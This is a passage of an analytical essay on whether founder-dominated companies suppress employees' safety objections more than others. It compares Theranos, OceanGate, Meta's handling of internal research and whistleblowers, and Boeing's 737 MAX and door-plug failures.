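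Fraud probably explains more of what happened at Theranos than founder control does. A chief executive who honestly overestimates a device can use an objection to improve it, but one who has already told investors that the device works may see a written objection as evidence against her. Holmes had told investors that Theranos made its own analysers and did not rely on other companies' machines, so even routine discussion of the Edison's limits was dangerous to her. A hired CEO committing the same fraud would have had the same motive to silence employees, but a board that could dismiss that CEO would have had a better chance of stopping the fraud once it found out.

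The case against founder dominance is stronger for OceanGate. The Canadian investigators found that the company's structure and composition, "power dynamics", and social and psychological factors hindered its risk management, and that it therefore failed to identify and address key risks to the hull. This is close to an official finding that how people related to those in charge contributed to the deaths. However, it does not separate Rush's legal control from his personal authority. It also cites the company's composition, and a small company has few people who can challenge its chief engineer or chief executive, whoever founded it.

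Weak regulation had an even clearer effect on OceanGate. The Canadian investigators found that submersibles are likely to operate without oversight if it depends largely on owners volunteering for it, and that Canada's approach let the Titan operate without independent verification. According to gCaptain, the Coast Guard found that OceanGate deliberately exploited gaps in the rules. A regulator with the power to ground the vessel might have made the same founder test the hull or stop diving. Theranos had also tried to evade its regulator, but a laboratory that sells tests to the public needs permission to operate.

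Secrecy made it harder for objectors at both companies to take their concerns outside. Confidentiality agreements gave each company a legal argument against former employees, and even a weak lawsuit can exhaust an individual. Large companies with professional CEOs use such agreements too, but Theranos and OceanGate differed in that once the founder had rejected an objection, nobody else inside the company was both able and willing to reverse the decision.

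### What two failures can prove

Dangerous companies can fail even when their leaders hear the bad news, as Holmes did repeatedly. Sharing the danger also doesn't ensure that a founder will take enough care, because a personal stake is a safeguard only if the founder believes the risk is real. Rush had more at stake than any shareholder could have, yet he took the Titan down without knowing how long its hull would last.

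Theranos employees kept objecting after Holmes had rejected earlier warnings, unlike the quiet workforce that Morrison and Milliken describe. OceanGate fits their theory of silence better, because the company punished a senior objector and the investigators found that firings discouraged others from objecting. At both companies, the objections challenged the founder's central idea, which was fingertip blood testing at Theranos and a carbon-fibre hull at OceanGate. A founder with a strong vision might be expected to resist such warnings most.

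Neither case can show that founders disregard warnings more often than professional CEOs do, because the record of almost any disaster includes a disregarded warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of disasters at founder-led companies involve a disregarded warning if founders are worse at listening than professional CEOs, and 85% do if founders are no different. Finding disregarded warnings in both disasters is then only about 1.25 times as likely if founders are worse (0.95² ÷ 0.85²). A reader who started at a 50% chance that founders are worse would raise it to about 56%.

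A better test would start before anyone knew which companies would fail. Researchers could list every company that built passenger submersibles for deep dives and record whether a founder ran it, whether it let outsiders certify its hulls, and what happened to employees who objected. They could do the same for start-ups that developed new blood tests. The lists would be short, but they would include founders who delayed a dive or a launch at an employee's request.

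## Facebook: objections that reached the founder

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, employed researchers to study how its products affected people, and they wrote down much of what they found. Some of their concerns reached the founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Whistleblowers and state attorneys general have since made many of the documents public, so outsiders can often see who received an objection and why the company rejected it. Most of the documents come from the company's accusers, who had a reason to choose the most damaging ones.

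### Zuckerberg's votes

When Facebook filed to go public in 2012, Zuckerberg controlled about 57% of the votes, partly because other shareholders had agreed to let him vote their shares. On 1 April 2026 he controlled 60.8%, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owns about 13.5% of the company, but his shares carry ten votes each. He is also chief executive and chairs the board.

Other shareholders have tried to change this. At the 2026 annual meeting, a proposal to end the dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion possible votes, which leaves 2.20 billion for everyone else. If every shareholder voted and he voted against the proposal, its share of the other votes was

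(0.265 × 5.62) ÷ 2.20 ≈ 68%.

If some shareholders did not vote, the share was even higher. The board opposed the proposal because it thought the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, an argument close to Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control.

### Early warnings about data, growth and Russia

Sandy Parakilas worked at Facebook for 16 months in 2011 and 2012 and was responsible for making sure outside developers' apps followed its data rules. In 2018 he told the British parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee about his time there. He has said that he warned senior executives that Facebook had little idea what developers did with users' data once they had it, and that the company did little in response. At the time, an app could collect data about its users' friends as well as the users themselves.

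Facebook ended most access to friends' data in 2014 and 2015. By then, a researcher had used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million people and had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle with the US government, according to Mishra's *Ex-WhatsApp Security Chief Claims Meta Blocked Safety Tools*. Investors who bought shares in 2017 and 2018 also sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of their case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

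Facebook accepted that people could fairly criticise how it had enforced its rules for developers, but denied being indifferent to privacy. British MPs were harsher in 2019. ITPro's *Facebook behaves like "digital gangsters" with customer data, MPs warn* quotes their conclusion that the company acted "only when serious breaches become public". Parakilas's warning reached executives, but there is no good evidence that it reached Zuckerberg, so we can learn little from it about how he responds to objections.

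In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly", which The Next Web (2018) reprinted. He argued that Facebook should keep growing by connecting people, even if "maybe it costs someone a life". Employees objected. Bosworth later called the memo one of the most unpopular things he had written at the company and said the debate had improved its products. Zuckerberg said he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*. Bosworth kept his job and is now chief technology officer.

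*Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (Morris, 2018) reports that after someone leaked the memo in 2018, some employees deleted their old comments and others urged the company to find the leakers. Colleagues can therefore discourage dissent without instruction from a founder. Deleting comments also makes it harder to find out later who had objected.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief, wanted the company to say more about Russian activity on its platform around the 2016 election. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Joel Kaplan, a policy executive, feared that publishing the findings would offend conservatives, and that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, sided with him. Facebook's public report in April 2017 did not name Russia. According to the newspaper, Zuckerberg took no part in the discussions about that report. Stamos later told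 a board committee that the problem was not under control, which angered Sandberg. Facebook reassigned most of his duties at the end of 2017, and he left the following year. The company admitted that it had been slow to spot the interference but denied that its leaders had tried to hide it.

### Research on teenagers and requests for staff

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on Instagram and teenagers. The state's complaint in *Massachusetts v. Meta* quotes some of the same research, as well as executives' emails. An October 2019 study found that teenagers "have an addicts' narrative" about their use of Instagram and wished they could spend less time on it.

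In February 2019, David Ginsberg, the vice president of research, sent a summary of research on teenagers' well-being to Sandberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In April, Ginsberg asked Zuckerberg to pay for more engineers to work on problems such as compulsive use. Susan Li, a finance executive, replied that the leadership team had declined.

Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, made a similar request to Zuckerberg in August 2021, warning that the company's well-being work was "both understaffed and fragmented". Massachusetts alleges that Zuckerberg did not respond for months. Clegg asked again in November and later reduced the number of people he was requesting, but Li replied that staffing was too constrained.

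In October 2021, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit before safety. He also asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would build a large research programme. This is a reasonable point, and Theranos and OceanGate never produced anything comparable. But a company can pay for research without acting on it, and Emily Dalton Smith, a product executive, wrote at about the same time that the "biggest gap" was getting the research into product plans.

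One proposal, Project Daisy, was to hide the number of "likes" on Instagram posts. In one trial, Instagram hid the counts on everyone else's posts, and in another it made an exception for certain popular accounts. Both versions reduced the harm users felt from comparing themselves with others, and in October 2020 researchers recommended adopting the change. Instagram instead made it an optional setting. According to an internal document, fewer than 1% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

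According to internal messages cited by Massachusetts, the change would have "non-trivial revenue impacts" and interfere with other goals. Meta's public explanation was that the change had been less effective than hoped. Both could be true, because a change can reduce social comparison without much improving teenagers' mental health. But the messages suggest that Meta left out an important reason.

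### Zuckerberg's decision on cosmetic-surgery filters

The clearest record of an objection reaching Zuckerberg concerns filters that simulate the effects of cosmetic surgery. In November 2019, Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, asked other leaders to support a ban. Mental health experts had told the company that the filters could harm vulnerable users, especially girls. According to *Massachusetts v. Meta*, everyone in the email discussion supported her until Bosworth wrote that he had mentioned the proposal to Zuckerberg. Bosworth added that Zuckerberg might want to review it and had questioned whether the filters did real harm.

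Stewart replied with a one-page summary of the evidence. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, said that the outside experts were nearly unanimous and that teenage girls were the main users. Vishal Shah, Instagram's vice president of product, also supported a ban, although he recognised that it would reduce usage. Staff arranged a meeting with Zuckerberg for 2 April 2020 and prepared a document describing their consultation with 21 independent experts.

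The day before the meeting, Meta canceled it and Zuckerberg rejected the permanent ban by email. He also told staff to lift or relax the temporary ban that had been in place while he decided. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was wrong. According to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off*, a separate complaint by a group of states alleges that Zuckerberg also dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic".

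Zuckerberg may have meant that experts had given opinions but nobody had measured the effect of these particular filters in an experiment that gave them to some users and not others. But the lack of data could equally have justified a delay, and as chief executive he could have ordered that experiment and kept the temporary ban until it finished.

Meta has since defended its policy, telling the Los Angeles Times (2023) that every major social platform has filters and that Meta bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery. Massachusetts disputes that the ban solved the problem, and alleges that filters mimicking the effects of surgery were still available in October 2023. The filters came up again when Zuckerberg testified at a California trial in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers for a young woman who blamed the filters for her body dysmorphia pointed to the advice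 of 18 experts Meta had consulted, and Zuckerberg said Meta had briefly disabled the filters.

Better escalation would not have saved the ban, because the executives who ran the products already supported it and might have adopted it if Bosworth had not told Zuckerberg. So in a founder-centric company, a direct route to the founder can also stop a safety measure that lower-level managers were ready to take.

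### Limits on research after Haugen's disclosures

Two former researchers told the US Senate in September 2025 that Meta responded to Haugen's disclosures by restricting research. Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage from 2019 to 2023. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says that company lawyers reviewed research plans, data and reports, and that Meta changed findings, kept sensitive results from other teams and had some evidence destroyed.

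Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from later research because it considered the answers too risky to know. He also said Meta told him to erase his team's evidence that underage users in Germany had received demands for sex acts and nude photos.

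Savage (2025) similarly says in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that a lawyer told her what she could study, and that she was made to feel she was risking her job if she pressed to investigate harm to children. She could not tell senators what percentage of children experienced harm because Meta had not let her find out. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn quotes guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead to discussion of dieting or body image.

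Meta called the allegations "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety. That figure is evidence against a total ban, but Savage and Sattizahn mainly complained about particular questions and findings. To judge their complaint, an outsider would need to know how many proposals Meta refused and what its lawyers removed from those it approved.

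If the researchers' account is accurate, the restrictions suppressed objections before employees knew enough to raise them. In Stewart's case, by contrast, Meta's leaders could read her evidence, even though Zuckerberg rejected her conclusion. Neither researcher showed that Zuckerberg ordered the restrictions. Sattizahn said that Bosworth argued individually with researchers who questioned them, and that Zuckerberg accused earlier whistleblowers of helping to build a "false narrative".

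Lawyers at any company in Meta's position would have had a reason to restrict research, because a written finding of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Haugen had shown how easily one could become public. Her disclosures informed outsiders, but they may also have made it harder for employees to study new dangers. Savage said she worried that her own testimony would make research harder for her former colleagues too.

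### Employees who went to outsiders

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, raised his concerns with Zuckerberg himself. According to Mishra, he alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. Meta said it fired him for poor performance. Hendrix explains in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (2025) that Baig sued Zuckerberg as well as the company.

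In March 2026, a judge dismissed the former cybersecurity leader's lawsuit against Meta without ruling on whether his security warnings were right. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported the kind of securities violation or fraud that the relevant law covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed the case without prejudice, so he could file it again. The timing of his firing is suspicious, but it does not establish the reason for it, since an employee who already expects to be fired may decide to file a complaint.

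Meta later dismissed two more researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had anonymously helped the Senate with its inquiry into virtual reality. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published a letter from their lawyers. The lawyers say that both men had excellent performance reviews, that Meta deleted a post in which DeFriez shared a newspaper article about the disclosures, and that Meta's lawyers tried to get Sattizahn to identify the two men in court. Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his job in a reorganisation, but to his knowledge nobody else on his team lost theirs. The letter contains only the employees' side, and nobody has yet proved retaliation.

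Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir about the company in 2025. Meta obtained an order that stopped her from promoting it, and is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of her severance agreement (Ortutay, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*, 2026). In her *Complaint* (2026), Wynn-Williams asked a federal court to lift the order. Meta says that the book contains false claims and that she accepted a large payment for agreeing not to disparage the company. Other former employees can see that criticising Meta might be expensive, whatever the court decides.

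### What the 2026 cases revealed

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. The verdict concerned what Meta told the public and did to users, so it does not settle whether Meta suppressed its employees' objections.

A larger case ended in August, about a week after the trial began in Oakland, California. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children* (Sorace, 2026) puts the figure at up to $17.1 billion and mentions only the 29 states in the federal case. Mosseri had begun to testify and defended Meta's record on child safety. The case settled before Zuckerberg could testify, so the jury did not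 hear him explain his decisions.

Meta agreed to set daily time limits for children, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features that encourage social comparison, such as "like" counts. Its own researchers had recommended hiding those counts almost six years earlier. As the regulator did at Theranos, outsiders with legal power obtained a change that employees could not. The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Through his shares, Zuckerberg bears about 13.5% of it, or $2.3 billion, and other shareholders bear the rest.

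### Which objections Meta suppressed and which it overruled

The table sorts the main episodes by how far each objection got. Several entries rely on allegations that Meta disputes.

| Objection | Furthest point reached | Who decided | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' access to data, 2012 | Senior executives | Unclear | None known | Apparently ignored |
| Naming Russia, 2017 | Sandberg, later a board committee | Sandberg | Might offend conservatives | Overruled |
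| More well-being staff, 2019 and 2021 | Zuckerberg | Leadership team in 2019, unclear in 2021 | Limited staffing in 2021 | Refused, the second time after months of silence |
| Hiding "like" counts, 2020 | Senior executives | Senior executives | Less effective than hoped | Overruled, with an optional setting |
| Surgery filters, 2020 | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Demand, and "no data" of harm | Overruled |
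| Research on children in virtual reality, from 2022 | Managers and lawyers | Managers and lawyers | Legal risk | Allegedly suppressed |
| WhatsApp security, by early 2025 | Zuckerberg | Unclear | Poor performance, for the dismissal | Baig dismissed, cause disputed |

Most of the older objections reached someone senior who rejected or ignored them. The most serious allegations of suppression concern the years after Haugen's disclosures. Meta may have become less tolerant of dissent once research had embarrassed it in public. The pattern could also reflect which employees came forward, since researchers who faced no restrictions had little reason to testify to the Senate.

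Zuckerberg's voting control changed little over this period, so it cannot by itself explain why Meta became more restrictive, if it did. Lawsuits and leaks are a better explanation. His control may still have affected how the company responded, because no other shareholder could threaten to replace him for responding badly.

### Would a professional CEO have chosen differently?

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it loses revenue when people spend less time on its apps. A professional CEO would have faced the same problem. Sattizahn said that teams working on Facebook's marketplace rejected simple safety measures because bonuses depended largely on engagement, and that colleagues on another product feared losing their jobs if they did not increase it. Under such incentives, managers can reject a safety proposal before any chief executive hears about it. But Sattizahn also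 said that staff were told the priority on growth came from Zuckerberg.

Other shareholders might not have pushed a professional CEO towards more caution. At the 2026 meeting, a proposal on child safety and executive pay won only 3.4% of the vote. That is about 9% of the votes Zuckerberg did not control if everyone voted, and somewhat more if turnout was lower. Shareholders may have disliked the proposal's details, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Zuckerberg alone was blocking investors' demands for child safety.

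The filters are the strongest evidence that a different chief executive would have made a different decision. The executives in the email discussion wanted the ban even though Shah expected it to reduce usage. If the board had made one of them chief executive, that person might well have kept it. But recommending a ban is easier for someone who doesn't have to explain the lost usage to investors, and a professional chief executive would have had the same authority to overrule the executives.

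Zuckerberg's voting control also gave him more freedom to accept a loss. In early 2018 he told investors that changes to Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, and defended this as better for users and for the business in the long run. A professional CEO might have found that harder to say. But Zuckerberg did not always use his control to choose caution, and he later rejected the filter ban.

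A professional CEO might also have lost the job after Cambridge Analytica or Haugen's disclosures, and a successor would have had less reason to defend earlier decisions. But boards rarely dismiss the head of a very profitable company, and Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Founder control ruled out a forced change of CEO, but the advertising business gave any chief executive a reason to resist many of the same objections.

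## Boeing: safety objections in a company without a controlling founder

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, has widely held shares, professional CEOs and no controlling founder. Its history can therefore help show whether a company can suppress its employees' safety objections without a dominant founder. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In January 2024, part of the cabin wall blew out of another MAX in flight.

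*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest record of what employees said before the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution, but it quotes many of Boeing's own emails.

### Objections to the design

In 2011, American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan for an all-new airliner and put new engines on the existing 737. One analyst expected this to cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. That promise gave managers a commercial reason to reject any safety feature that would change how pilots flew the plane.

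Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates the plane's speed from other data if the usual sensors fail. Boeing already fitted it to the 787. An internal document from 2014 recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes to stop pilots losing control of Boeing planes. Accidents of this kind had killed 1,573 people between 2002 and 2011. In an internal complaint after the crashes, Ewbank said that employees had raised the idea three times and that managers had rejected it because of its cost and the training it might require. He later told a Senate committee that a manager had argued against the system in 2015, saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

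This objection was overruled. According to press reports cited by the House committee, the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, made the final decision. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the whole MAX programme, said he first heard of the proposal from the press. Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. The committee thought it could have given the pilots in Indonesia another clue that a sensor had failed, but the pilots in Ethiopia correctly diagnosed the failure and still crashed.

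Other objections concerned MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, which could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, one engineer questioned this reliance. In June 2016, others asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings or the software kept activating. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately. The committee also found that Teal approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which suggests that the engineers' doubts never reached him in a usable form and that reassurance from colleagues was enough to stop a warning from going further.

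Boeing also kept relevant information from airlines and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing withheld this because it believed the rules did not require disclosure.

Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, discouraged airlines from asking for simulator training. In June 2017, he complained in a message that Lion Air, whose plane later crashed in Indonesia, might need a simulator, perhaps "because of their own stupidity". Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about such messages. But Boeing had given Forkner's team an award in 2016, after the FAA provisionally approved the shorter training, so employees could see what the company valued without being told to silence a customer.

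### Ed Pierson's request to stop the production line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that workers were exhausted and that pressure to meet the schedule was leading them to bypass established procedures. Thirty-eight unfinished planes stood outside the factory. Pierson recommended stopping the line until the workers had caught up.

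Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before the schedule. But Pierson had to send another email and wait more than five weeks before they met. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the military would stop in such circumstances, and Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing was then increasing production from 47 planes a month to 52. At an estimated profit of $12 million to $15 million per plane, delaying 47 planes by stopping for a month would have delayed roughly $560 million to $700 million of profit.

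Pierson retired early that August. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then sent Boeing's lawyers a detailed list of the factory's problems. On 19 February 2019, he wrote to every member of the board. None of them replied, and the second plane crashed 19 days later. He and his lawyers then sent three letters to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview with him.

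Pierson reached almost everyone an employee could, including directors who had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Boeing had no controlling founder who could have stopped those directors from investigating. They may have assumed that the company's lawyers were handling the matter, since a lawyer had already spoken to Pierson. But employees gain little by going over management's head if the board leaves their warnings to management.

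Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but admitted it had not slowed production when Pierson first raised them. Pierson said nobody at Boeing had told him what the company found. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His warning about the factory may therefore have been correct even though it did not predict those crashes. News accounts that connect the warning too closely to the crashes overstate his evidence.

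### Investors, schedules and distance from the factory

Some workers at Renton asked for a pause in September 2018. According to a Seattle Times report cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price. The concern about the share price supports Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control, since a founder with most of the votes could have let the price fall. Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, and $17.4 billion on dividends. The economist William Lazonick argued that these payments may have left too little for testing and safety analysis.

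But the other two reasons would also have applied to a founder. Airlines were waiting for their planes, and suppliers had hired people to make parts. Holmes launched Theranos's tests under similar pressure from a customer. Research on injuries at companies straining to meet earnings forecasts suggests that financial pressure can make work more dangerous even without a founder in charge.

According to the company's own biography of William Boeing, who founded it in 1916, he found badly cut wooden parts in his factory and trampled them until they broke. He said he would rather close down than send out such work. Companies often tell flattering stories about their founders, and it was easier to stop work in a small workshop than in a factory supplied by about 600 companies. Still, the story illustrates the kind of authority that defenders of founder control have in mind.

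Employees also blamed the growing distance between executives and engineers. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997 and moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had intended to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House committee that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering. This fits Morrison and Milliken's prediction that employees keep quieter in companies with many levels of hierarchy and top managers from outside.

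Distance does not explain everything, though. Pierson wrote in his email to Boeing's lawyers that one of them had told him the leaders in Chicago already knew about the delays at Renton. If so, the news had reached them 1,700 miles away, and still no one stopped the line. The employees who described the cultural change were also looking back after two crashes, when it was natural to see earlier decisions as the start of the trouble.

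### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing has had this kind of authorisation since 2009. Its designers prepare evidence that a part or system meets the rules, and more than 1,000 other Boeing employees check the evidence, witness tests or inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing while doing this work, but Boeing pays them, and refusing to approve something may delay one of its products.

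In November 2016, Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure from the rest of the company, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% had experienced it in more than one situation. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles, among other things.

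When Congress asked Muilenburg about the survey, he pointed out that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. But an employee can know how to report pressure and still be under it from a manager who controls their next promotion. The survey does not show how often the pressure changed a decision, or whether it was worse than at other manufacturers. It is still unusually good evidence because Boeing collected it before either crash, so the answers were not influenced by a need to explain the crashes.

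Independence alone would not have been enough, because these employees checked whether the plane complied with the rules. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS and said in a draft report that it had found no violations. An employee who thought MCAS was dangerous might therefore have had no rule to cite when refusing to approve it. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

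### Distrust after the reforms

In 2019, Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee, made all engineers report to the chief engineer, and separated the roles of chair and chief executive. The company also launched Speak Up, an online system for reporting concerns confidentially. After the crashes, Congress ordered a review by a panel of outside experts and FAA staff. The panel spent a year examining whether such measures worked, conducted more than 250 interviews, and published its conclusions in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024.

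Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. They were also unsure which reporting system to use, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the reports made to managers, and employees who did use a formal system did not always learn the outcome. Managers who decided employees' pay and promotions could also be asked to investigate safety reports from their own chain of command. Some employees hesitated to report concerns because they feared retaliation. The design of a reporting system can therefore discourage objections even if a company's leaders sincerely ask to hear them.

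Boeing had moved its certification staff into a separate organisation, which the panel considered an improvement. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions, and some employees reported unwanted changes to their assignments. FAA employees also described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's certification staff, without consulting either. An employee who refuses to approve a design may therefore need support from FAA managers as well as protection from Boeing managers.

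The panel also examined executives' bonuses. Product safety accounted for 5 of the 116 percentage points in the company's score for 2022, or about 4% of the annual award. Executives may have other reasons to care about safety, including the enormous cost of a crash, but a bonus like this gives them little extra reason to welcome a warning that delays production.

These findings rely mostly on interviews, and the panel did not estimate how many objections employees withheld. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which might have made them more guarded. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including 44 directed to Boeing alone.

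### The missing bolts and the normalization of deviance

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines MAX about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

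The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the error to the Renton factory. In September 2023, workers opened the plug to repair rivets without completing the required paperwork. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to close it was working. Because there was no record of the job, no inspector checked it or had a chance to object to the missing bolts. Michigan Public reports that seventeen months after the accident, investigators still did not know who had closed the plug.

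The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems in how it handled the removal of parts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" may help explain how such problems persist. Small departures from what people originally considered safe can come to seem normal, without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier for engineers and managers to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

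The mistake is to learn too much from a run of good luck. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in every 200 uses. The chance of using it 50 times without an accident is

(1 − 1/200)^50 ≈ 78%.

Workers who have used it 50 times will probably have seen nothing go wrong, so a colleague who objects will have to explain why something that has always worked is dangerous. The objection can fail even if no manager threatens that colleague.

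Pierson's description of workers bypassing procedures in 2018 and the undocumented repair in the same factory five years later fit this pattern but don't prove it. The workers who handled the door plug may not have known the procedure, as the emphasis on training suggests. Accident board officials said that Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes since the accident, but that both needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

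### What the courts left undecided

*Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case over the MAX crashes at the US government's request, although he disagreed with the request. Boeing's executives will therefore probably never have to explain under oath at a criminal trial what they knew. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court. That admission establishes that Boeing must answer for the deaths, but it does not identify who blocked or ignored which warning.

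Boeing's shares are widely held, but investors have still had difficulty holding the company or its leaders to account for the door-plug failure. In July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders who accused Boeing of putting profit before safety could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). A Delaware court also dismissed a suit against current and former directors and officers, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports.

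The best-known retaliation case also ended without a clear answer. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, alleged that the company had punished him for reporting defects. He died in March 2024, before a judge ruled on his complaint.

### Companies with and without a dominant founder

The table sorts the main documented cases by who dominated the company and what happened to the objection. Some entries rely on disputed allegations.

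| | Suppressed or discouraged | Rejected or left unanswered | Heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant founder | OceanGate's dismissal of Lochridge; Meta's alleged limits on virtual reality research | Warnings to Holmes at Theranos; the proposed ban on surgery filters at Facebook | In part: Facebook's optional setting for hiding "likes" |
| No controlling founder | Pressure on Boeing's certification staff; fear of retaliation among its employees | Synthetic airspeed; Pierson's request to stop production | In part: the quality checks Boeing says it added after Pierson's warnings |

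The bottom row shows that a company can suppress or disregard safety objections without a dominant founder. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this, and the silence of hospital staff also supports this conclusion. At Boeing, the evidence is stronger for disregard than for suppression, because Ewbank's and Pierson's objections both reached people who could have acted on them. The evidence of suppression comes mainly from employees' reports of pressure and fear.

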